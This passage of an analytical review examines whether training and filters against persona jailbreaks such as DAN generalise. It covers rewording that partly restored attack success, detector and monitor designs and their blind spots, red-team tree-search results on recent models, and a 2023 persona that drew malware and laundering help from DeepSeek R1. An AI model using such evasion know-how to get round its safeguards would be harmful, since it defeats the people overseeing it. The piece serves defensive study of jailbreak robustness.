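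The decline in GPT-3.5's ability to follow instructions, discussed below, doesn't explain the refusals either. A model that ignored DAN's instructions would still answer 2, just without the persona.

Shen and colleagues don't report how many of the blocked prompts they checked in this way, how often the model refused, or whether it had refused such questions in June. The last omission matters little, since the June snapshot answered 67% of forbidden questions under the same prompts and is unlikely to have refused arithmetic. The lack of counts is a more serious problem. Claude v1.3 rejected a harmless question under AIM and Evil Confidant but answered it under Developer Mode, so a model can respond differently to different blocked prompts. A general statement about GPT-3.5 may hide similar differences.

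### What rewording restored

If the safeguard recognised the prompts by their wording, rewording them should defeat it. To test this, Shen and colleagues reworded the 55 prompts with six automatic methods that kept their meaning, and therefore their characters. They then measured the ASR again on the November snapshot.

Every method raised the average attack success rate (ASR), from 10.3% to between 26.9% and 38.8%. The ASR of the single best prompt rose from 47.7% to between 51.7% and 85.7%. The method that produced the best single prompt raised the average only to 27.9%, so the prompts that gained most were exceptions.

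This is evidence against the idea that the November change taught GPT-3.5 something about the characters. The reworded prompt still used the DAN character, so a model that had learned to refuse when playing DAN should have kept refusing. Part of the protection must have depended on how the prompts were worded.

Rewording recovered at most half of the effectiveness the prompts had lost. If the patch had blocked only their original wording, reworded prompts should have worked about as well as they did before it, when their success rate was 67%. Their best average was 38.8%, slightly below the 41.6% baseline for asking plainly.

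The number of tries needed also suggests that the safeguard was sturdier than the averages imply. The researchers needed seven to ten rewordings, on average, to beat a prompt's original ASR, even though most prompts started below 10%. If every rewording of a prompt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be roughly one in seven to one in ten, and most rewordings would have had no measurable effect. The most effective prompts needed fewer tries, from under two to just over three.

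It isn't clear which of these attempts the reported averages describe. If the researchers kept rewording a prompt until a version beat the original, then recorded only that version's result, the averages would have had to rise. An average over all rewordings, including the failures, would be a fairer test of whether the safeguard depended on wording, and it might be much lower than 38.8%.

The ASRs also give reason to doubt that a simple text-matcher was at work. A filter that checked only the prompt would treat it the same way whatever the question, so each prompt's ASR should have either fallen to near zero or stayed near its old level. But in November, 16 of the 55 prompts had an ASR of 10% or more, and none exceeded 47.7%, although the best had reached 99.7% in June. These intermediate rates could come from a filter that scored the prompt and question together, a model that refused some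 of the time, or a change to both the filter and the weights.

### The three prompts that survived

Three small-community prompts kept an ASR above 80% on the November snapshot, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT. Some Discord users tried to keep their prompts off public platforms, so prompts from there may have been less likely to reach OpenAI. If so, these three are the best candidates for held-out prompts in the data set, and the patch failed on them.

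We shouldn't read much into this, because the researchers mention only the three Discord prompts that survived and don't say how many others in the sample the snapshot blocked. Discord's prompts may also have been stronger to begin with, since they made up eight of the sixteen small-community prompts with an ASR above 95% before the update.

The absence of such survivors among the large communities also does not show that OpenAI targeted those communities in particular. The researchers tested more than twice as many prompts from the small communities. If 2.3% of prompts survived in both groups, a sample of 55 would contain no survivors about 27% of the time.

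The surviving prompts do support the search explanation. A patch that leaves about one in forty prompts fully effective is strong, but with more than a thousand jailbreak prompts in circulation, it would still leave a couple of dozen that worked.

### Snapshots after November

If the November result came from training that generalised, we might expect later snapshots to keep it. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5's June and November snapshots and the one from 25 January 2024 against three automated methods for producing jailbreaks, one of which starts from human-written prompts. Resistance improved from June to November, then fell in January.

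GPT-4's refusal rates also rose and fell from version to version. The January 2024 version had the highest refusal rate under all three attacks, while the April 2024 version had the lowest under the attack that starts from human-written prompts.

Because this protection comes and goes, it looks more like a component that a developer can switch on, adjust or remove than something the model learns cumulatively. It is also possible that OpenAI trained the January model differently and accepted more jailbreaks in exchange for better performance elsewhere.

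Liu, Cong and colleagues also gave the snapshots ordinary classification tasks, and the November one did by far the worst. When asked, without any examples or tampering, whether a film review was positive or negative, it was right 18.9% of the time, compared with 87.4% for the June snapshot and 74.2% for January's. Guessing would get about half right, so the model can't simply have been bad at reading reviews. The researchers found that it often ignored the required reply format.

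They suspect that OpenAI's new safety systems made the model worse at other tasks. Their evidence is an OpenAI announcement from the same month about systems that keep "GPTs" within its usage policies. But GPTs are custom versions of ChatGPT that users can build, so the announcement may not describe the snapshot.

Liu, Cong and colleagues also found that the November snapshot refused more forbidden questions than the other two even without a jailbreak prompt, whereas Shen and colleagues found no change in this baseline. The studies used different sets of questions, and their disagreement makes it less certain that the November update only patched jailbreak prompts. Even if the model became stricter in general, that wouldn't explain why it refused to add 1 and 1.

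Few programs may have used the November snapshot. According to Liu, Cong and colleagues, the plain model name in OpenAI's API pointed to the June snapshot until 16 February 2024 and then moved directly to the January one. OpenAI's documentation had announced a switch to the November snapshot for December, but this evidently didn't happen. A program that used the plain name would have skipped the November snapshot, which blocked the known jailbreaks best, and gone from a snapshot on which those jailbreaks worked to one that resisted attacks less well than the November snapshot. These tests don't establish which snapshot the ChatGPT app used in those months.

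Even a dated snapshot may not have stayed the same. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) reports testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. On GPT-3.5, all but one of the attacks became less effective over time, and small fluctuations continued after the switch to the January snapshot. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have kept making minor changes. Random variation between runs could also explain the fluctuations. But if OpenAI did adjust a filter around a fixed model, that would support the view that some of the resistance outsiders measured came from outside the model.

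### The results and the four explanations

The table scores each result against the four explanations. "No test" means the result would look the same whether or not the explanation were true.

| Result | Character-bound safety | Patches attach to wording | Competing instructions | Broad protection and many users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer DANs beat DAN 5.0 on one model | Against, if OpenAI had patched DAN 5.0 | For, if OpenAI had patched DAN 5.0 | Compatible, since newer versions may apply more pressure | Compatible, since users publish what works |
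| AIM fell from 78% to 31% on GPT-4 | No test | No test | Slightly for | No test |
| Small communities fell 0.80 as much as large ones | Against the strict form | Against, unless the groups share text | For, if the patch resisted pressure that the prompts share | For |
| ASR fell below baseline, and the model refused 1 + 1 | Against | For | Against, unless the patch made the model resist the pressure itself | No clear prediction |
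| Rewording raised the average ASR to at most 38.8% | Against | Partly for | Slightly against | Partly for, since most rewordings failed |
| Three of 129 lesser-known prompts survived | No test | No test | No test | For |

Character-bound safety fits the results worst, but how poorly it fits depends on what the assistant learned. Suppose that OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 to refuse any message that demands a rule-free character, and that the model learned to refuse the entire message. Lesser-known characters would then fail along with famous ones, the ASR would drop below the baseline, and a sum inside the prompt would go unanswered, even if safety belonged entirely to the assistant. Only the rewording results are hard to explain this way, because the reworded prompts still demand a rule-free character.

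The wording explanation fits the harmless questions well but the lesser-known prompts poorly, unless those prompts borrowed heavily from the famous ones. Someone with the data could check how much text the 129 prompts share with the 55. If the prompts with the least shared text lost as much effectiveness as the others, the safeguard must have recognised something more general than phrases.

An input classifier trained on a large and varied collection of jailbreaks would fit most of the results in the table. It would catch many unfamiliar prompts, even when the question was harmless, but it would miss a few and work less reliably when the wording changed. OpenAI has not said that it used one. If it did, the ratio of 0.80 measures how well the classifier recognised new jailbreak prompts, not how well GPT-3.5's refusal training would have carried over to an unfamiliar character.

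## Training against some jailbreaks and testing on unseen ones

OpenAI never said which prompts its 2023 patches covered, so outsiders can't tell which personas were new to the model. Researchers who patch an open model avoid this problem because they choose the training data and can leave some personas out. Li and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They trained two open chatbots, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to refuse harmful requests paired with 100 personas, then tested them with personas from a separate source.

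### Refusals under a hundred personas

The training personas came from an automated search for character descriptions that get models to give harmful answers. Li and colleagues kept only personas that were shorter than 120 tokens and succeeded at least 60% of the time, and they favoured personas that differed in meaning. These are short character sketches, unlike the prompts for DAN and similar jailbreaks, which contained hundreds of tokens of rules and tricks.

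The training data had 35,000 examples:

- 10,000 were preference pairs with a persona. Each pair has a harmful request under one of the 100 personas, a safe reply, and the harmful reply that the persona had drawn from a model. Training raises the probability of the safe reply relative to the harmful one.
- 10,000 were preference pairs with no persona.
- 15,000 were supervised examples, which the model simply learns to imitate. Three fifths were ordinary tasks and two fifths were harmless requests that sound risky. For a third of the 15,000, another model wrote the reply while playing a random persona.

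With about 5,000 helpful replies given in character, a persona alone does not predict a refusal.

### Matching the reply given without a persona

Li and colleagues also added a consistency term to the training objective, which penalises the model when a persona changes its reply to a harmful request. For a request $q$ and a persona $p$, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PIC}} = \mathbb{E}_{p,q}\left[\sum_y \pi(y \mid q)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid q)}{\pi(y \mid p,q)}\right]$$

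where $\pi(y \mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $y$ when the user asks plainly, and $\pi(y \mid p,q)$ is the probability when a persona accompanies the question. The quantity in brackets is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows when the persona makes the model's usual replies unlikely.

As an invented example, suppose the model can only refuse or answer. Asked plainly, it refuses 95% of the time. Under a persona it refuses 20% of the time, so the divergence is $0.95 \ln(0.95/0.2) + 0.05 \ln(0.05/0.8) \approx 1.34$. If training raises refusals under the persona to 90%, the divergence falls to about 0.02.

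Training keeps the plain reply fixed as the target. Otherwise the model could also close the gap by making its plain replies more like the persona's, and it would then answer harmful requests from everyone.

The term can only train the model to copy its own default behavior, so if the model answers a harmful request when asked plainly, the term also trains it to answer that request under a persona. Li and colleagues therefore keep the preference pairs, which identify the safe replies.

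Li and colleagues base their theoretical argument for the term on mutual information, which measures how much the reply depends on the persona in the prompt. They prove that a KL divergence of this kind is an upper limit on that dependence, so reducing the divergence should reduce the dependence. But their method swaps the two distributions in the divergence, so the proof motivates the method without strictly covering it. They made the swap on purpose, because the direction used in the proof can push a model toward a single stock refusal, whereas theirs penalises the loss of any reply the model would often give.

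### Results on unseen personas

The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) of the unseen personas over seven sets of harmful requests, and each model's average refusal rate over five sets of harmless requests.

| Training | Unseen personas, Qwen | Unseen personas, Llama | Harmless requests refused, Qwen | Harmless requests refused, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 30.2% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
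| Preference training only | 44.7% | 15.2% | 6.7% | 16.2% |
| Supervised training only | 12.2% | 7.5% | 19.7% | 15.8% |
| Both | 9.9% | 7.2% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| Both, with the consistency term | 5.4% | 5.2% | 9.1% | 17.9% |

Preference and supervised training, both fairly standard methods, account for about 92% of the total fall in ASR on unseen personas in both models, and the consistency term accounts for the rest. For Qwen, the consistency term's main benefit may be that it lowered both ASR and needless refusals.

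The transfer ratio is the fall in ASR on held-out personas divided by the fall on patched ones. It can't be calculated because Li and colleagues don't report the ASR for the 100 training personas after training. But ASR can't fall by more than 100 points, and Qwen's fell by 50 points on unseen personas with both standard methods, so its ratio is at least 0.50. The same reasoning gives Llama a minimum of only 0.23, because its ASR on unseen personas started at 30% and had less room to fall.

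A general rise in refusals could produce these results without any special resistance to personas. We can check this on two of the request sets, because Li and colleagues tested them with and without unseen personas.

| Model and training | HarmBench, asked plainly | HarmBench, unseen personas | WildGuardTest, asked plainly | WildGuardTest, unseen personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 12.5% | 63.3% | 6.3% | 21.1% |
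| Qwen, both standard methods | 6.5% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, with consistency term | 6.5% | 5.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Llama, before | 12.5% | 25.5% | 2.6% | 12.9% |
| Llama, both standard methods | 8.3% | 8.0% | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama, with consistency term | 7.5% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.8% |

Both models became stricter about plain requests, but that explains only a small part of the change. Before training, personas raised Qwen's ASR on HarmBench by 51 points. After training, they raised it by 5 points with the standard methods and not at all with the consistency term. (Elsewhere the paper gives Qwen's original rate on plain HarmBench requests as 2.8% instead of 12.5%, which would make the original effect of personas larger.) On WildGuardTest, personas still added about 3 or 4 points in both models.

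It is less clear that training on personas caused the improvement. Li and colleagues describe the supervised examples as ordinary tasks and harmless requests, yet adding supervised training to preference training cut Qwen's ASR from 44.7% to 9.9%. Training on helpful answers to harmless questions should not have that effect. The supervised set may contain more refusals than described, since another model wrote "safe" responses to the risky-sounding requests and may have declined some of them. The baselines may also have used different data, which Li and colleagues don't specify.

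Testing a model trained on the same mixture without the 10,000 persona pairs would settle this. If it resisted unseen personas equally well, the fall in ASR would be due to general refusal training. *Self-RedTeam*, which trains a model against attacks the model generates itself, is a partial substitute for this comparison. Li and colleagues say such methods mainly target jailbreaks that reword the request. Self-RedTeam cut the ASR of unseen personas from 60.1% to 34.0% for Qwen and from 30.2% to 20.7% for Llama. Training on other kinds of attack therefore seems to help against personas, but much less than Li and colleagues' full mixture.

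### How new the test personas were

The training personas started from descriptions used to study role-playing chatbots. The test personas started from personality types in the style of the Myers–Briggs test and were developed with an older search method. Li and colleagues used them only for testing.

The wording of the test personas is less independent. Every training and test persona uses the same short template, with labelled slots for the character and the question. Both searches used the same editing instructions, and Qwen3-Max appears to have rewritten the descriptions in both. In the terms used for variants of DAN, the test personas are new characters in similar wording, at least in the template.

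The models might therefore have learned to give their usual reply whenever a harmful question appears in that template. This would be real protection, and unlike a phrase-matching filter it would depend on the question, but it might not carry over to persona prompts written differently. Li and colleagues measured how similar their strongest training-search personas were to one another but don't report the similarity between the training and test sets, which would be more useful here.

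Two other tests don't rely on the template. One uses the 1,405 jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected in 2023, and the other uses 2,000 synthetic jailbreak requests from the WildJailbreak data set.

| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, with consistency term | Share of ASR lost | Llama, before | Llama, with consistency term | Share of ASR lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen personas, same template | 60.1% | 5.4% | 91% | 30.2% | 5.2% | 83% |
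| Prompts collected in 2023 | 32.9% | 14.0% | 57% | 13.3% | 3.2% | 76% |
| WildJailbreak | 45.8% | 24.2% | 47% | 12.5% | 2.4% | 81% |

Llama's ASR fell by a similar proportion on all three tests, as we would expect if it had learned something general. Qwen's fell much more on the template it had trained with, so part of its protection may depend on the template. But both collections contain many methods besides personas, so Qwen may have resisted unfamiliar personas well and other attacks badly.

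The prompts from 2023 are also a weak test of held-out characters. Alibaba and Meta released these versions of Qwen and Llama in 2024, after the prompts became public, and may have trained on some of them. Many of the prompts are templates that need a forbidden question added, and it's unclear whether Li and colleagues added one to each prompt they collected.

### One persona or a hundred

Even if we take the result at face value, it shows what happens after training on 100 varied personas, whereas a developer who blocks DAN trains on only one. With one character, the model can learn to refuse based on DAN's name, backstory or wording alone. Training on 100 different characters favours a general rule about harmful requests.

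Protection could also spread without any general rule, simply because 100 personas leave few gaps. Suppose that training on one persona protects a model against a small share $c$ of all possible personas, those that happen to resemble it, and does nothing for the rest. If the resemblances are independent, training on $n$ personas protects against a share

$$1-(1-c)^n$$

With the two standard methods, Qwen's ASR on unseen personas fell by about 84%. This model reproduces that figure if $c$ is 1.8%. Training on one persona would then stop fewer than 2% of new ones, and training on ten would stop about 17%. At the other extreme, the first persona might have taught Qwen the general rule and the other 99 added almost nothing. Both accounts predict the same result at 100 personas, and Li and colleagues didn't train on fewer.

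The two accounts also imply different histories for ChatGPT. If training on a persona protects only against similar ones, early patches against DAN would have done little against AIM, and OpenAI would have had to train on many different personas before new ones stopped working. ChatGPT would then have seemed narrowly trained at first and broadly protected later, even though it learned the same way throughout.

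### Refusing to play and refusing in character

Li and colleagues used a role-playing benchmark to test whether training had damaged the models' ability to play characters. Scores hardly changed for Qwen and fell slightly for Llama, whose character consistency score went from 2.69 to 2.63. This counts against the idea that the models had learned to refuse every role.

The experiment doesn't show what the models do when a character receives a harmful question. The consistency term rewards a reply that matches the one the model gives without the character, so the model could satisfy it either by dropping the character for that reply or by refusing in character. In the one example the paper prints, the refusal keeps some of the character's worldly tone, but one example can't show which behavior is usual. If the model typically drops the character, safety may still belong only to the assistant,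 and training may have only taught the assistant to step back in when a question is harmful.

Needless refusals rose moderately. Qwen refused 9.1% of harmless requests after the full training, up from 5.4%, and Llama refused 17.9%, up from 12.8%. The worst result was on harmless requests designed to resemble harmful ones, where Llama's refusals rose from 28% to 33%. These tests don't appear to attach a persona to the harmless requests, so they don't measure whether the models would refuse a harmless question inside a jailbreak persona, as GPT-3.5's November 2023 snapshot did when asked to add 1 and 1.

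### Training a safe character

Pang and colleagues strengthened the model's default character instead of teaching refusals under many characters. They had Qwen3-Max invent an honest, kind and capable person and answer questions as that person. The questions came mostly from personality tests and a survey of social values, which different characters answer differently. Qwen3-Max also turned the questions into everyday situations, so that the trained model would learn more than how to fill in questionnaires. The training data never describe the character, so the model has to learn the character's values from the replies.

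The data also included 240 harmful questions with refusals. For comparison, Pang and colleagues trained the same models on a data set of the same length, with ordinary refusals to the same 240 questions and ordinary conversations instead of the personality material.

They call several of their tests out-of-domain, but these tests hold out only topics, not characters. One source has 36 categories of harmful request, of which they used 18 for training and the rest as unseen categories. They also trained on seven of the 13 categories in another source.

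The more relevant test puts harmful questions inside jailbreak prompts from Shen and colleagues. The 240 refusals in training appear to be responses to plain questions, so Pang and colleagues' training did not include these prompts. The table shows how often each model answered the jailbreak prompts and how often it answered plain questions held out from training.

| Model | Plain questions, ordinary refusal training | Jailbreak prompts, before | Jailbreak prompts, ordinary refusal training | Jailbreak prompts, safe-role training |
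|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.4% | 53.7% | 26.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 1.8% | 76.8% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1.8% | 66.6% | 30.1% | 13.7% |
| LRC-4B | 0.0% | 70.3% | 59.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.0% | 61.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.0% | 7.2% | 1.3% | 7.2% |

The first four are base models, not yet post-trained, although LRC-4B learned from an assistant model and already refused most plain harmful questions. The last two are finished assistants.

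Ordinary refusal training generalised far better to new questions than to jailbreak prompts. After it, Qwen2.5-3B answered only one of 285 held-out plain questions but still answered about a quarter of questions inside jailbreak prompts. The strict form of character-bound safety predicts no spread to prompts that replace the assistant, but the ASR fell by half or more in three of the four base models. The tests combine personas with other jailbreaks, so they can't show whether the remaining failures are due to the character, the wording or the pressure to comply.

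After ordinary refusal training, Gemma2-2B had an ASR of only 3.9% under jailbreak prompts, but it fully answered only 24.4% of the harmless requests in a test of over-refusal. A model that doesn't fully answer most requests that sound risky will resist many jailbreaks without having learned much about them. After safe-role training, Gemma2-2B fully answered 42.0% of the harmless requests and had an even lower ASR under jailbreak prompts.

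Safe-role training beat ordinary refusal training on three of the four base models. On Llama3.1-8B, it more than halved the attack success rate under jailbreak prompts with the same 240 harmful questions, and it raised the share of harmless requests that the model fully answered from 30.0% to 54.0%. This gives some support to the view that what a model learns about its own character affects its refusals. However, safe-role training both added personality material and replaced stock refusals with ones that appealed to the character's values, and either change could explain the difference.

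Safe-role training left both finished assistants more vulnerable to the jailbreak prompts than ordinary refusal training did. Pang and colleagues suggest that these models already have a settled character, so further training has to modify it instead of building one. ChatGPT is also a finished assistant, so the gains on base models may be more relevant to how developers should build an assistant than to how they should patch one.

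The same paper also tested whether a character resists jailbreaks better when it is trained into the weights than when it is described in a prompt. Pang and colleagues described the safe character in LRC-4B's system prompt, and the model's average ASR over five tests fell from 37.2% to 33.0%. Training the character into the weights instead lowered it to 18.8%. One plausible reason is that a character described only in a prompt competes with any character the user's prompt describes, and the model often adopts the user's.

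Another test forced each model to begin its reply agreeably, which defeats a model that relies on opening with a refusal. This raised Llama3.1-8B's average ASR over three sets from 3.1% to 42.6% after ordinary refusal training, but only from 0.9% to 16.5% after safe-role training. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, though, safe-role training did worse than ordinary refusal training, with an ASR of 28.6% compared with 17.2%.

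Pang and colleagues used this forced opening to measure transfer between topics. They divided the ASR on unseen topics by the ASR on trained ones and treated a lower ratio as better generalisation. On one set of requests, Qwen2.5-3B's ratio was 0.86 with ordinary training and 0.55 with safe-role training. But a ratio below 1 means the model did better on the unseen topics than on the trained ones. Training on a topic is unlikely to make a model worse at refusing it, so the unseen topics were probably easier already, and the ratio reflects both their difficulty and any transfer.

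### A filter and the prompts it has seen before

Filters should be tested separately. Piet and colleagues trained a detector once and never updated it, and nine months later it was missing 5.5% of jailbreaks. That figure may not show how quickly a filter goes out of date, because the data contain far fewer new jailbreaks than it suggests.

Their data set has 3,900 jailbreaks. About 3,000 come from JailbreakChat, which had only 76 usable texts. To imitate real use, the researchers drew ten prompts for each day. Half the time they chose in proportion to a prompt's total votes, as a casual user might, and half the time in proportion to how fast its votes were growing, as an enthusiast might. They paired each drawn prompt with a different harmful request so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising requests, though it could still succeed by memorising the 76 texts.

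At most 76 of the 3,000 draws can be the first appearance of a text, so at least 97% repeat a text from earlier in the period. Most are therefore easy for a detector that is retrained weekly, since a new text is unseen only until the next update adds it to the training data. The other 900 jailbreaks, from Shen and colleagues' collection, are more varied.

The paper doesn't report what share of the later prompts reuse a text from the first month. If the detector caught every reused text, its overall miss rate of 5.5% would mean that it missed 11% of new texts if half the prompts were new, and 27.5% if a fifth were. The detector could therefore be considerably worse at recognising new persona prompts than its overall miss rate implies, but still catch most of them.

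The choice of harmless examples probably also made the task easier. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts resemble ordinary role-play. Piet and colleagues replaced the harmless prompts in Shen's collection, many of which were about role-play and world-building, with real chatbot conversations because the originals didn't reflect typical use. They also removed 1,036 prompts that set up a single explicit story and could not be reused for other requests. A detector trained on the resulting data could learn that long role-play prompts are usually jailbreaks. It would then generalise well to new characters, but its low false-alarm rate would not measure how much innocent fiction it would block.

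Piet and colleagues tested the detector on two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG, which were absent from the data. Among attacks that produced harmful replies, the weekly-updated detector caught 10% of the AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the GCG ones. It generalised well only within the family of human-written prompts it was trained on.

Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that doesn't depend on wording. When a reply looks harmful, the monitor separates the jailbreak from the request and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each of a different type. If the replies cover at least five types of harm, it labels the prompt a jailbreak. It caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG ones. On the ordinary data it caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies, with false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts. Renaming DAN would not help the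 prompt evade the monitor, because the monitor tests what a prompt does. But the monitor works only after the model has given a harmful reply, so it is better suited to finding examples for the next patch than to blocking a new persona on its first use.

### One example of each attack

A developer who has just learned of a new jailbreak may have only one example. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a defence generalises from so little data. They used six kinds of automated attack on three chatbots, gave each defence a few successful examples of every kind, and tested it on further examples of the same kinds and on modified versions of them.

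They had a language model write 1,000 jailbreaks similar to a single example, each for a different harmful request, a technique they call proliferation. The strongest defence was an input classifier trained on these jailbreaks. After seeing one example of each attack, it cut the ASR by an average of 99.6% for attacks of the same kind and 93.6% for modified versions. The researchers set the classifier's threshold to keep its refusal rate at the original level, and refusals of harmless requests rose only minimally.

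Peng and colleagues also tried regular expressions, patterns that match particular strings of text. Given one example of each attack, these cut the ASR of the same attacks more than fifteenfold, but they lost considerably more of their effectiveness on modified versions than the trained classifier did. We would expect this difference between a patch tied to wording and one that recognises an attack more broadly, and it appeared even though both defences used the same examples. We can therefore learn little about a filter from a failed variant of DAN unless we know what sort of filter it was.

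Without proliferation, the trained classifier had an average attack success rate of 12% over the original and modified attacks combined. With 1,000 generated examples per attack, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The researchers kept the amount of training data the same by repeating examples when they had fewer, so the improvement came from more varied examples.

The modified attacks closely resembled the originals. For example, one attack hides the request in a code, and its modified version uses a different code. Another claims that the model's rules have changed, and its modified version adds a demand about how the reply begins. This attack is the most similar to Developer Mode, but none of the six has a named character. Peng and colleagues also gave the defences examples of all six attacks, so they never tested a classifier on one attack after giving it examples of only the other five.

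The generated examples varied the harmful request while imitating the style of the attack. That suits a patch against one prompt that many people use for different questions, as they did with DAN. To prepare for new characters, a developer would presumably have to generate prompts that vary the character too. Peng and colleagues didn't try this, so their result doesn't show whether a filter trained on DAN and 1,000 imitations of it would recognise a new character.

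## Old and new personas against models of 2025 and 2026

Years of patches may have given models general protection against personas, or may only have blocked many individual prompts. We can't tell which from the fall in posts about DAN.

Testing the same recent model on old public prompts such as DAN and on personas written after its training would help distinguish narrow patching from broad protection. Narrow patching should produce a low attack success rate (ASR) for the old prompts and a high ASR for the new personas, while broad protection should produce a low ASR for both.

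A gap in success rates between old and new personas is only moderate evidence of narrow patching. People who write new prompts test them against current models and keep the ones that work, whereas people wrote the 2023 prompts to work on that year's ChatGPT. New prompts therefore have an advantage even against a broadly protected model.

### Fixed templates and adaptive attacks on Claude

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports something close to this comparison for three of Anthropic's recent models. Its automated attacks included fixed templates and a tree-of-attacks search. The templates place a harmful request inside prewritten text, such as a role-play, a cipher or a request for an encyclopedia entry. In the search, another model writes prompts, reads the replies and improves the prompts that come closest to succeeding. An apparent success counted only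 if at least four of five judge models from different companies confirmed it.

The fixed templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts against each model, or about 100 times. The tree search did much better. The last column of the table is the product of the first two.

| Model | Search attempts that got a reply | Successes among those replies | Successes among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
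| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.1% | 9.7% | 5.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76.4% | 12.1% | 9.2% |

On every model, the search succeeded at least 27 times as often as the templates. Narrow patching would produce a gap like this, but so would a larger number of tries. If each prompt has a 0.2% chance of success, 50 independent tries have roughly a 10% chance of at least one success. A search that writes dozens of prompts per request could therefore produce most of the gap even if none of its prompts were better than a template.

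The two rates also don't measure the effect of personas alone. The 0.2% figure covers several kinds of template, including role-play, and prompts from a tree search don't have to include a character.

The search broke Fable 5 less often than Opus 4.8 overall, mostly because Fable 5 replied less often. When Fable 5 did reply, the search broke it about as often as it broke Opus 4.8. A missing reply could come from a separate filter as easily as from the model's own training, so Fable 5's lower overall rate is poor evidence of better refusal training. Fable 5.1 replied more often than Fable 5 and failed slightly more often when it did, so the newer version was not harder to break.

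*ADVERSA* (2026) tested newly written attacks on three models, with five conversations per model. The attacks succeeded in two conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and one with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, or 4 of 15 in total (95% confidence interval about 8% to 55%). Gemini faced fewer attacks than the others because the model that wrote the attacks refused to write three of them.

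Three of the four successes came in the first round, when the attacker gave a harmless-sounding reason for the request, such as academic research. A model that resists every persona could still fail this test, so successful new attacks on recent models are weak evidence that patches against personas were narrow, unless the attacks use personas.

### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. AISI uses the term for an attack that gets one model to answer a wide range of harmful requests, as DAN was meant to do. The institute's first public overview draws on two years of testing, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

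That overview, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, compares attempts to jailbreak two systems, released six months apart, into answering requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to break the second. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

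The result of the second test is roughly what we would expect if developers had blocked the known tricks and left few new ones that work. If an expert tried a new idea every ten minutes, one success in seven hours would mean that roughly one idea in 42 works, close to the one in fifty used above to illustrate a broad patch. The ten-minute pace is invented, but the example shows why a success after seven hours doesn't imply that most new jailbreaks work.

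AISI doesn't name the two systems behind the 40-fold difference, and they may come from different developers, so the difference doesn't measure progress on one model. AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent systems, while others took experts many hours to break. The choice of systems could therefore account for much of the difference.

Resistance to jailbreaks can also vary by topic. AISI needed much more time to jailbreak one model for biological misuse than for other kinds of harm, and it notes that developers may design a monitoring model for a single category. A monitor that looks for dangerous biology would block an answer whether it came in the voice of the assistant or of DAN. A system that takes seven hours to break on biology may therefore have learned nothing about refusing in character.

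Models don't seem to become safer just by becoming more capable. AISI compared models' scores on a general benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition on AI agents. The benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them.

### A 2023 persona on DeepSeek R1

When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, outsiders could test that view. *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025), by the cybersecurity company KELA, reports that the "Evil" persona prompt from early 2023 got R1 to give detailed instructions for laundering money and to write malware. Leo, another persona from 2023, also worked. KELA says that GPT-4 and GPT-4o resist the Evil prompt "when phrased in its original form".

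KELA presents this as a patch that OpenAI made and DeepSeek did not, but GPT-4 may have resisted the prompt from the start, at least outside the system prompt. The prompt casts the model as an evil confidant, so it is probably Evil Confidant. In 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 already resisted Evil Confidant unless they moved it into the system prompt.

R1 didn't refuse the Evil prompt, even though it is a strong model that reasons before it answers and learned from text gathered long after the prompt became public. The protection in ChatGPT must therefore come from something OpenAI did to its own models or put around them, although KELA's test doesn't show which.

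It also can't show whether OpenAI's protection is narrow. That would require testing GPT-4o with a persona OpenAI had never seen. KELA's phrase about the original wording suggests that rewording might help, but KELA reports no test of a reworded prompt.

KELA gives only individual examples. It reports no success rates and no test of whether R1 would have answered the same questions without a persona. KELA also sells a service for testing AI systems, so it benefits when a popular model looks unsafe.

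A later DeepSeek model had a similar weakness. *Security Stress Test*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a jailbreak shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 also worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek seems not to have patched this jailbreak, so the result can't show how far a patch generalises. Patching is also more limited here than for ChatGPT, because DeepSeek publishes the weights of these models and can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

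### Old and new prompts on one open model

Llama-3.1-8B allows a more direct comparison because several groups have attacked it with prompts of different ages.

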